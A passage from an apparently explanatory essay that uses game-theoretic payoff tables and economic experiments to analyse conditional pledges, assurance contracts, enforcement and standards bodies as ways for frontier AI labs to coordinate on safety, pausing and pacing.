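Amodei replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does this, but not always.

By Farrell's reasoning, a lab's pledge is easier to believe if the lab profits from keeping it than if keeping it is a sacrifice. But rivals also have to want to follow. Like Ann and Ben, who each preferred to match on a different letter, labs may all prefer restraint to a race and still resist the form of restraint that burdens the leader least. Embedded evaluators are a fairly good choice here because METR was already working with several of the labs and no lab's business depends on keeping evaluators out.

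A limit on speed would be more contentious. If every lab slows by the same amount, the lab that is ahead when the limit begins stays ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's safe equilibrium, the leading firm slows down until the other catches up. Amodei, by contrast, writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company because it can pull the others up with more force, though he acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. A rival would learn much more about Anthropic's intentions from a promise to let it catch up than from a promise to slow down together.

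## Do pledges of the form "we will if they will" help?

A lab that promises to be careful whatever its rivals do risks ending up with the lowest payoff in the table (2). It can avoid that risk by making a conditional pledge instead. The strictest kind is an assurance contract, which is binding but takes effect only when enough parties have signed. Crowdfunding works in much the same way, with sites charging backers only if the total pledged to a project reaches a target.

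### A contract for five labs

In the earlier example, each of the five labs gets 9 if all are careful, 5 if all race, 2 if it is careful while the others race, and 8 if it races while the others are careful. Suppose a mediator offers them an unbreakable contract to be careful, which takes effect only if all five sign. If any lab refuses, they all go on racing.

| | The other four all sign | At least one other lab refuses |
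|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 9 | 5 |
| **Refuse** | 5 | 5 |

The contract rules out the payoffs of 2 and 8. A signer cannot end up careful among racing labs, because the contract doesn't bind it until all the others have signed. A refuser cannot race while the others hold back, because its refusal frees them to race too. Signing is never worse than refusing, and it is better by 4 if everyone else signs. A lab can therefore sign even if it trusts none of the others, whereas without the contract it should be careful only if it is about 93% sure that each of the others will be.

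### Why the labs might still not sign

Signing is often no better than refusing, though. If two labs have already refused, a third lab's decision makes no difference because the contract will lapse anyway. Every outcome with at least two refusals is therefore an equilibrium, including the one where nobody signs. An outcome with a single refusal is not an equilibrium, since the refuser could raise its payoff from 5 to 9 by signing.

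In practice, signing also requires lawyers to negotiate the terms, and investors may infer from it that the company expects to grow more slowly. Suppose these drawbacks lower a lab's payoff by 0.5 whether or not the contract takes effect, and let P be the probability that the other four labs all sign.

- Signing brings 9P + 5(1 − P) − 0.5, which is 4.5 + 4P.
- Refusing brings 5.

The lab should sign only if P is above 1/8. If the labs decide independently, each of the other four has to be about 59% likely to sign, which is much less trust than the 93% needed without a contract. A cost of 2 would raise these thresholds to 1/2 and 84%, so a high cost of joining removes most of the contract's advantage.

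Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998). In his version, an entrepreneur offers the contract, profits if it succeeds, and pays each signer a small sum if it fails. Suppose a sponsor promises each signer 0.6 if the labs' contract lapses. A lab that signs then gets 5 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 5.1 if the contract fails and 8.5 if everyone signs, against 5 for refusing. Signing is better whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is the one where everyone signs, in which the sponsor pays nothing.

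The remedy fails if one lab prefers racing, like the lab in Fudenberg and Koh's model that put the yearly danger at 0.03. No small payment would persuade it to sign, and its refusal would cancel the contract for everyone. The sponsor would then owe the other four money. Labs that expected the refusal might sign just to collect the payment, so their signatures would be no evidence that they wanted restraint.

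### When a lab would rather cheat

An assurance contract can also help where a public promise cannot. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the game, racing while the other four labs are careful brings 10, so a lab does better by racing even if it fully trusts the others to be careful. The contract rules out that payoff because it makes the other four careful only if that lab has signed too. Signing therefore still brings 9 if all five labs sign and 5 if they don't, while refusing still brings 5.

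The contract works reliably only if it is binding. If nobody enforces it, each lab can sign, wait for the other four to take care, and race for 10. All five labs reason this way, so they all race and each gets 5, as it would have without a contract. With the original payoff of 8, an unenforced contract is somewhat more useful, because a lab that expects the others to keep their word does best by keeping its own. But a written promise is still open to Aumann's objection to cheap talk, because a lab that intends to race would also sign.

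Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose inspectors sometimes catch a cheating lab early enough for the others to resume racing before it has gained anything. A cheating lab gets 5 if it is caught and 10 if it isn't. If inspectors catch a share c of cheats, cheating brings 10 − 5c on average, which is less than the 9 from complying when c is above one in five. Even fairly weak inspection can therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma back into a game with a safe equilibrium, provided it works quickly.

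### What happens when people can get their money back

Economists have mostly studied assurance contracts in groups paying for something they will all share. In *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed a game in which people give whatever they like towards a good with a fixed cost, and get their money back if the total falls short. Even with the refund, it is an equilibrium for nobody to give. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that the inefficient equilibria disappear if players avoid any strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than another, and allow for a small chance that others will make mistakes.

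The same reasoning applies to the five labs when signing itself doesn't lower a lab's payoff. Refusing is then never better than signing, so a lab that thinks there is even a tiny chance that the other four will sign should sign. If signing itself lowers the payoff by 0.5, refusing is sometimes better and the argument fails.

In laboratory tests, refunds helped less reliably than this proof suggests. In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986), Robyn Dawes and colleagues gave each member of a group of seven $5 and promised everyone $10 if enough members gave theirs up. About half did. When givers got their money back if the group fell short, the share rose only a little. When those who kept their $5 had to pay it anyway if the group succeeded, nearly nine in ten gave. People seemed to worry less about wasting their own money than about others getting the $10 without paying.

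A contract that takes effect only if every lab signs removes both worries, because no lab can stay out and still benefit. A contract that can take effect without one or two labs removes neither worry completely.

Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker found another weakness in refunds in *The Assurance Problem in a Laboratory Market* (1989). Groups reached their target more often with a refund, but some members still tried to pay slightly less than their share and leave the rest to others. Similarly, each lab negotiating a joint standard could press for the version that burdens it least.

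Tabarrok's payment has done better in experiments. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas (2021) offered some contributors a bonus if a project failed to reach its target. Bonuses could raise the share of projects that succeeded by half or more, and offering them only to early contributors worked as well as offering them to everyone. For AI safety commitments, this would mean offering the bonus to the first two or three labs to sign, which have the least reason to expect the rest to follow.

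A pledge can also have more than one level. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Reischmann and Andis Sofianos (2022) let each person offer to give a certain amount if the group's total reached a certain level. The organiser then carried out the largest set of mutually consistent offers. The three researchers proved that people who keep revising their offers, while avoiding any that would let others exploit them, settle on outcomes where nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Reischmann and Oechssler had earlier tested a simpler version, in which people either gave or did not, and found that contributions were higher than when people gave unconditionally.

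This design would suit pacing better than it would suit an all-or-nothing pause. A lab could offer to cut the computing power it uses for training by 10% if the industry cut a certain amount, and by 30% if the industry cut more. A cautious lab and a sceptical one could then both join without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

In all these experiments, the experimenter carried out every promise automatically, so the results show what conditional pledges can achieve once enforcement is solved. For AI labs, enforcement is the harder part of the problem.

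### Signing up to safety in a simulated race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes enforcement in its model. Two developers race for a prize that takes about 100 rounds of safe work to reach. An unsafe developer saves the cost of precautions and moves one and a half times as fast, but may lose everything it has earned in a disaster.

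With the numbers in the main examples, two safe developers earn an average of 51 each per round. Two unsafe developers earn 77 each, multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. If only one developer is unsafe, it earns 152.4 multiplied by that chance, and its safe rival earns 0.6. The game therefore changes with the level of risk.

| Chance of disaster for an unsafe developer | The game between two developers |
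|---|---|
| Below 34% | Both earn more if both are unsafe |
| 34% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt in which joint unsafe play is risk-dominant |
| 78% to 99% | Stag hunt in which joint safety is risk-dominant |

In the two middle rows, both developers would be better off if both were safe, but a population of developers who copy whoever is doing well drifts towards being unsafe. In an extension of the model, each developer could offer before a race to be safe in every round, and the agreement took effect only if both offered. A developer that refused could be unsafe without penalty. One that signed and then cheated could be slowed from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5. If its rival had to impose this penalty, the rival also slowed down, by 0.3 steps a round in one version and by 1 step, its entire speed, in another.

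At intermediate levels of risk, the most successful strategy was to offer the agreement, be safe with anyone who accepted, be unsafe with anyone who refused, and punish anyone who cheated. Being unsafe with refusers is essential, because otherwise a developer could refuse and still benefit from a rival's caution. The population became safer when punishing others only slightly reduced the punisher's own payoff, but when the reduction was large, developers who signed and then cheated survived. Results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalty, though halving the penalty weakened them.

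Han and colleagues argue that this voluntary system is better than punishing all risk-taking, because it lets developers take worthwhile risks. Their model fits frontier AI least well here, because it assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. Mutual risk-taking therefore counts as desirable in the top row even when each developer faces almost a one-in-three chance of disaster. If the disaster also harmed the public, much of that row would belong in the prisoner's dilemma or beyond it. Even a developer that was honest about refusing to sign would then endanger everyone.

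The model also assumes that someone can slow down a developer that cheats. The researchers suggest doing this by damaging its public reputation or through legal contracts. They also cite an experiment by Todd Cherry and David McEvoy (2013) on environmental agreements without a strong authority to enforce them, in which members paid a deposit that they would lose if they broke the agreement. AI labs could do this without any government, but the deposit would have to be very large to matter to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

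### The conditions the labs have set themselves

None of the conditional pledges that the labs have made binds them in this way, and the conditions vary widely. The oldest pledge is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

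OpenAI's promise applied if a rival was about to win, whereas an assurance contract applies if the rivals hold back too. The promise could still have made the race safer, because a leader has less reason to cut its precautions if its closest rival has promised to stop competing. But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a competitor was safety-conscious enough to qualify, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements, so a leader without such an agreement could not have relied on the promise.

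In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI that do not include this promise. Altman wrote instead that there would probably be periods when the company had to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles changed, but did not explain why the old promise was missing. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. In June, the company's public policy agenda named the five new principles as its guide (OpenAI, 2026), although the Charter was still on OpenAI's website that month.

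Anthropic's June 2026 statement is closer to an assurance contract, because it depends on the other labs slowing or pausing too. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause, but Favaro and Clark were more cautious. They wrote "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", which is a forecast rather than a commitment, and the forecast depends on verification tools that nobody had built.

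The psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus saw this as a rhetorical move ahead of Anthropic's share sale. According to Outlook Business, he said the company wanted people to talk about "an option they don't actually plan to take". A conditional pledge commits a lab to little when its condition is unlikely to be met. One way to judge whether a lab means its pledge is to see whether it puts any resources into making the condition achievable. On that test Anthropic did better than Marcus predicted, because it later let in embedded evaluators, whom Amodei described as the key to verifying any pacing commitment.

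But Anthropic's willingness to pause has become less clear. In November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and argued for slowing it instead. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The June statement covered both slowing and pausing, so a rival can still expect Anthropic to match a slowdown but now has less reason to expect it to match a full pause.

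Even a sincere pledge of this kind can leave everyone waiting. If every lab says that it will slow down once the others verifiably have, they would all keep this pledge if they all slowed down, but also if none ever did. The second outcome is the equilibrium in which nobody signs. An assurance contract improves on such pledges only because it binds everyone at once, such as at the last signature or on an agreed date, and no lab has proposed a moment like this.

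Coordination is easier when one lab has already acted, as Anthropic had when Altman promised to match its embedded evaluators. Matching an existing commitment avoids the wait for someone to go first, but it only works for steps that some lab is willing to take alone.

OpenAI has also used the opposite kind of condition. When it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to judge that relaxing them did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm and announce the change, and it would have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a similar provision.

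A clause like this makes it less risky for a lab to start out careful, since a lab that can respond to a careless rival may avoid being stuck with the payoff of 2. It may also deter the rival, which knows that its advantage will shrink. But one careless release could let the next lab loosen its rules, which would give a third lab grounds to do the same. OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than the offender slows this decline but doesn't stop it, because the minimum level of care still falls with the least careful lab. The clause also doesn't commit OpenAI to restoring its safeguards if the rival improves.

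### Europe's offer to do more

Governments have tried conditional pledges on climate change. In 2007 the European Union's leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20% from their 1990 level by 2020 regardless of what other countries did, and by 30% if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The EU repeated the offer in 2009, before the Copenhagen climate summit.

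Other countries made conditional offers around the same time. Australia promised 5% and Norway 30%, rising to as much as 25% and 40% if their conditions were met. Japan promised 25% if all the major economies joined a fair agreement. Each government set its own conditions and decided for itself whether the others had met them. The EU never judged that they had, and its 2020 target stayed at 20%.

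The offer was weak for two reasons that also apply to AI labs. "Comparable" is as vague as "adequate safety", so no country could know what it had to do to trigger the larger cut. The extra ten percentage points were also too small, at roughly 1% of the world's annual emissions, to persuade the United States or China to change its energy policy. Rivals would likewise have little reason to respond to a lab that offered to lengthen its safety tests by a week if they did the same.

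By 2019, before the pandemic, the EU's emissions had fallen about 24% below their 1990 level. The EU had promised less than it could deliver and held back the rest to bargain with, but it got nothing in return.

The Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had a much more precise condition. It would take effect once at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Anyone could calculate whether the condition had been met. After the United States withdrew, the treaty could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia, which ratified it in late 2004 after agreeing terms with the EU for joining the World Trade Organization. The treaty took effect the following February.

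A clear condition thus brought countries in, but it also let the last important one demand something in return for joining. It did not stop countries from leaving, either. Canada announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, when it was far from meeting its target.

### What a working pledge has to specify

Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A pledge also has to name the labs that must join and provide a way to check that they comply. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that they would negotiate and third parties could verify. The most detailed design for such an arrangement dates from 2023.

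In *Coordinated pausing*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett proposed that labs test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research. The other labs learn of the failure and do the same. Researchers then contain the model, find out why it failed and make it safer, and work resumes once the labs meet agreed safety thresholds.

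Alaga and Schuett described four versions. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or sign contracts with a single auditor that tests everyone's models. A law could also require them to pause. The table compares the auditor version with the pledges described above.

| | Who must join | Trigger | Who checks | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
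| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Nobody else | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | Nobody named | Nothing named | Nobody named |
| The EU's offer, 2009 | Developed and more advanced developing countries | "Comparable" commitments | Each government, from published targets | The 2020 deadline | The EU |
| Anthropic's statement, 2026 | Labs at or near the frontier | The others verifiably slow or pause | Systems not yet built | Nothing named | Nobody named |
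| Alaga and Schuett's auditor version, 2023 | Ideally every frontier lab | Any lab's model fails a set of tests | The auditor | Agreed safety thresholds | The auditor |

The payoffs favour requiring every lab to sign. If four signatures out of five are enough, the fourth lab to sign commits itself while the fifth remains free to race. Signing is then a gamble again, because the fourth lab may get 2 when refusing would have brought it 5. Requiring all five signatures makes signing safe but gives each lab a veto, much like Russia's.

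The trigger is the best part of the design. All the labs respond to the same event, so each needs to trust the others less than if they decided separately. A lab that finds a dangerous capability also has more reason to report it, since it gets 2 if it stops alone and 9 if its report stops everyone. A shared pause would therefore weaken the motive to overlook danger that Williams and Freund saw in Anthropic's old policy.

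Under a pledge to pause after a failed test, a lab that has fallen behind could be tempted to trigger a pause with a doubtful result, because the pause would halt the leader. An independent auditor could guard against this better than labs testing themselves could.

Alaga and Schuett left the most difficult definitions open, including how dangerous a result must be to count as a failure and how much one model must resemble another before its developer has to stop too. They wanted the threshold to be high, because a pause is so disruptive, but not so high that a dangerous model would pass. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but respondents could agree with that statement and still disagree about what "sufficiently" means.

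Compliance with pledges is harder to check than compliance with the treaties they often imitate. Anthropic distinguished between detecting that a lab has broken its pledge and verifying that it has kept it, which is a higher standard, and considered even detection much harder for AI than for other technologies. The equipment used to train models has many ordinary uses. The company cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification can work, but noted that such arrangements took decades to build. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary called the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

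Labs can begin before solving all of this. If the others would resume racing at once, the earlier calculation suggests that a one-in-five chance of catching a cheat may be enough to deter cheating. Alaga and Schuett suggested starting with either whistleblower protection programmes or an outside body with the right to see documents, interview staff and attend meetings. Labs could adopt either before agreeing on any trigger.

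The rule for ending a pause affects whether labs will join. A lab that fears an endless pause will value joint care at less than 9. If doubts about the release rule reduce that value to 6, a lab facing a signing cost of 0.5 should sign only if it sees at least an even chance that all the others will, up from one in eight when the value was 9. Amodei thought the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense because nobody could say what labs would do with the extra time. A release rule based on specific safety work would show how labs would use that time, and it would also reassure investors.

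The 2023 calls were unconditional. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, asked every lab to stop training its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. An assurance contract is designed to deal with this problem, but the commitments, notifications and penalties that would make it work are also the features most likely to expose the labs to liability under competition law.

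## What do standards bodies and industry forums add?

If labs promise to pause when a model shows "sufficiently" dangerous capabilities, or to maintain "adequate" safety, someone has to decide what those words mean. Otherwise, two labs can each keep the promise as they understand it and still suspect each other of cheating. A standard specifies in writing which practices count. It doesn't make a lab want to be careful, but it lets other labs recognise when it is being careful.

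Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, write that firms that agree on what they want need only hold a meeting, or appoint a leader whom all agree to follow, to settle such questions. Their subject is compatibility standards, the design rules that let one company's products work with another's. Agreement is harder when each firm has its own design to defend. A firm with many existing products wants a standard compatible with them, and a firm that is behind may try to delay a standard that its rivals are ready to meet. AI labs have similar motives. The lab whose testing procedure becomes the norm carries on as before while the others retrain staff and rebuild their tools, so the labs are like Ann and Ben, who each wanted to match on a different letter.

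### Committees and markets

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways for firms to reach a common design. They can negotiate in a committee before any of them commits, or one firm can commit to its own design in the market, without negotiating, and hope the others follow.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Two labs each want their own safety test to become the common one. A common test is worth 9 to the lab that designed it and 7 to the other, while two different tests are worth 5 to each. Every round of delay cuts the final value by 10%. In the market, each lab chooses each round whether to commit to its own test or wait. If only one commits, the other follows, because 7 beats 5. If both commit in the same round, they are stuck with different tests. In the committee, each lab chooses each round whether to insist or give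 way, and if both give way they toss a coin. The table shows the equilibrium in which the two labs behave alike.

| | What each lab does in a round | Chance of ending with two tests | Average number of rounds | Value to each lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Commits 61% of the time | 44% | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Committee | Gives way 30% of the time | None | 2.0 | 7.3 |

A market, in which each lab commits on its own, is quicker than a committee, in which they negotiate, but the labs lose more by rushing to commit first than they would by arguing. Farrell and Saloner found the same pattern in their model. The committee was slower but more likely to reach agreement, and it did better than the market even after they allowed for the value of speed. A mixture, in which firms negotiate but any of them can still commit alone, did better than the committee because one firm's commitment can end an argument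 that would otherwise drag on.

The labs have used something like this mixture since 2023. Anthropic published its safety framework without waiting for other labs. Others followed, and the labs have since discussed the contents in several forums. They now use the same type of document, but each still sets its own danger levels.

Firms also have less incentive to follow a safety standard than a compatibility standard. A firm that ignores the common modem standard loses customers because its modems won't connect to anyone else's, whereas a lab that ignores a common safety test suffers no such loss and may release its model sooner. A committee can settle which test the labs should use, but in the two-lab table each lab must still be more than 75% sure that its rival will use it. The vote itself may make labs more confident of this. Farrell and Simcoe point out that standards bodies can rarely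 enforce anything, so a vote in favour is partly a signal that the members intend to adopt the standard.

### How commercial stakes slow a committee

Committees also get slower as more money depends on the result. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, a draft of a paper published in 2012, measured this at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many Internet standards. Between 1993 and 2003, the Internet changed from a largely academic network to a commercial one, and the share of IETF committee seats held by company employees (Simcoe's "suit-to-beard" ratio) increased.

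The same committees also publish documents that are not standards but go through the same editing. Nobody gains much by winning an argument over these documents, so the time they take is a baseline for the routine work. Compared with that baseline, each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time it took to write a standard. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which adds about eight months for a typical standard.

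Some of this delay may be worthwhile, because proposals improve while members argue. In Simcoe's model, the argument goes on too long only when the winner gains a lot and has no easy way to compensate the losers. AI labs fit that description because their committees would consist almost entirely of company representatives, and competition law makes companies nervous about paying one another to agree. Eight months is also longer than the labs took between major releases in 2026, so a test could be out of date before the committee finished it.

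Standards bodies can shorten arguments between their members. In Farrell and Simcoe (2009), *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, a neutral outsider who can break a deadlock works better than either endless argument or an immediate random choice, even if the outsider doesn't know which proposal is best. A government agency could do this for the AI labs. Members can also standardise only the parts they already agree on and leave the rest to each company. Farrell and Simcoe call the result a "framework", a term the AI industry also uses for its safety policies.

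### Thresholds or paperwork

A standard helps labs coordinate only if it sets a specific level that a model must meet, because a vague line can't serve as a focal point. Most of the bodies working on AI have so far specified other things.

| Body | Main output by late 2026 | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Briefs and technical reports on good practice, and an agreement to share information | Vocabulary and methods |
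| ISO/IEC 42001 | An international standard for managing AI within a company | Procedures that an auditor can certify |
| European standards committee | Draft standards for "high-risk" uses of AI | Procedures and product requirements |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests of particular models, and draft guidance | Methods of measurement |
| METR | Comparisons of the labs' safety frameworks | Nothing, but it shows where the frameworks overlap |

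Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. By the end of July 2026, the Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, many with words such as "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. Two of the 2025 briefs deal with thresholds, but each member still chooses its own thresholds. In the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), its director credits it with a key role in pioneering safety frameworks. That claim is hard to check because the Forum's own members wrote the first frameworks. Its information-sharing agreement of March 2025 may matter more for coordination, since a lab that regularly hears from its rivals about threats and weaknesses has less need to guess what they are doing.

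ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assess risks, assign responsibility and keep reviewing the results. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate shows that a company has a process for deciding how much risk to accept, but not how much it accepts.

Laws that rely on technical standards can be delayed when the standards are late. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards that would support the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline, and in November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. These standards concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so they would have done little to settle when a frontier model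 is too dangerous to release.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests models that labs submit voluntarily, and it has also examined Chinese models. It reports what a model can do but doesn't set a pass mark. METR's comparisons show that the labs' safety frameworks share headings, such as danger thresholds, protection against theft and conditions for halting development. A lab can see from these comparisons that its rivals have thresholds too, though two companies can use similar words for very different levels of danger.

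A newer body might go further. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order didn't win enough support within the administration.

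Li Jia (2026) reports on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that the planned authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and spell out how labs should carry out their existing promises. It would also set the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation, a kind of threshold that the other bodies have avoided. Meta and many developers of open models would fall outside the first round. The planners had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the federal centre, which some of them thought had too few resources. No one had set out how the authority would enforce its rules. Separate minimum control standards are due in January 2027.

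### Europe's Code of Practice

The most developed voluntary standard for frontier models is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and it called for a code to explain how to fulfil them. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, chaired four working groups and took comments from nearly a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. They wrote three drafts, missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 and finished on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. Their role was something like that of Farrell and Simcoe's neutral outsider, because companies could lobby them but could not veto the text.

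The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, but the chapter on safety and security applies only to the most powerful models. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). These thresholds are precise, but they determine who must follow the rules, not how safe a model must be. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to danger, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount.

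Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must write a framework covering four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. For each, they must define risk tiers in advance based on measurable capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and normally bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already on the market or they can't find anyone suitable. The Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two to fifteen days depending on the harm, but lets each company decide where its tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable.

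More than two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had signed the Code by the time the duties took effect on 2 August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it had to show in another way that it met the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

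Signing the Code brings three legal advantages. A company can use the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act. The AI Office focuses on whether the company keeps to the Code, which makes supervision more predictable. The Commission may also count the company's commitments in its favour when setting a fine, which since August 2026 can be up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that don't sign have to explain how else they comply and can expect more requests for information. Only a formal European standard, not the Code, can create a legal presumption that a company complies.

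The legal background makes the Code more useful than a pledge between labs. Meta refused to sign but was still bound by the Act, so the other companies could sign without fearing that a rival would be free to do as it liked. All the signatories also took on the same duties on the same day and could see who else had signed. However, they could not tell from the signatures how strict the others' tiers would be.

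### From custom to law

Voluntary practices can acquire legal force even where no statute refers to them. In a negligence case, a court decides whether a company took reasonable care, often by looking at what similar companies do. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, explains that a safety commitment can become part of that test once companies adopt it to address a recognised risk, experts agree that it works, and it becomes common, though not necessarily universal. A company that skips it is then easier to sue if someone gets hurt.

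In the two-lab table, liability based on custom lowers the payoff from racing against a careful rival, because the rival's conduct is evidence of what a reasonable lab would have done. It lowers the payoff much less when both labs race, since each can cite the other's conduct in its defense. It therefore helps maintain a safe equilibrium once labs have reached it, but does little to help them get there.

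Courts can still hold a company liable for following a careless industry custom, though. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting sensible precautions. Meeting a weak industry standard therefore helps a lab's defence but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

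Negligence law has other limits. A claimant has to show that the missing precaution caused the harm, and can sue only after the harm is done. A catastrophe could also cost far more than any lab could pay, so the damages a lab faces could be much smaller than the harm it risks causing.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires some developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must explain how the developer takes account of national and international standards and industry best practices, which gives documents like the Frontier Model Forum's reports a role in the law. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

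The law therefore makes a published promise more than cheap talk, but the developer still chooses what to promise. The developer can also loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which the law did not prohibit. The law helps rivals mainly by requiring a lab to disclose when it weakens its rules. The penalty is tiny beside these companies' revenue, but it may still encourage them to promise less.

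Vague wording in a company's framework weakens the law further, because it makes the framework harder for regulators to enforce and for rivals to rely on. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when a model could also act on its own for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

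### Can a low floor rise?

Courts and legislatures that borrow an industry's standard inherit its weaknesses, so it matters how demanding the standard is. Critics of self-regulation expect committees to settle on whatever the least willing member will accept. In Simcoe's model they do, because a proposal passes only if every member prefers it to further debate. Real committees usually need only a large majority, so they can outvote a stubborn firm.

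An outvoted firm can leave, however, and this makes the critics' case stronger for AI safety than for ordinary standards. A modem committee can do without a small manufacturer, because everyone else's modems will still connect. But if a disaster can come from whichever lab is least careful, an AI safety committee needs to keep every lab capable of causing one, so even a lab with a single vote has considerable power over the text. Companies can also choose which standards body to approach. Farrell and Simcoe describe a model by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole in which firms take their designs to the body most favorable to them whose approval will still persuade customers. Finding a favorable body becomes easier as more of them write AI safety standards.

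Defenders of voluntary standards reply that a low minimum standard is a start, and that labs can raise it once they have learned to trust one another. Wildeford gives the example of airlines, which adopted safety practices through their industry associations that later formed the basis of federal rules. A weak common test is also a small burden, so labs need less trust to adopt it, and each then gets evidence that the others keep their word. The workers in Brandts and Cooper's experiment kept up their effort after the bonus fell because they had already seen their colleagues make an effort.

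But a first agreement can stick. In Van Huyck and colleagues' median game experiments, nearly all groups stayed where the first round had put them, and companies that have built their procedures around a standard have a reason to defend it. The labs' record adds to this concern, since Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its safeguards if a rival did. Wildeford adds that aviation had decades to improve and could learn from its crashes, while AI companies may have neither advantage.

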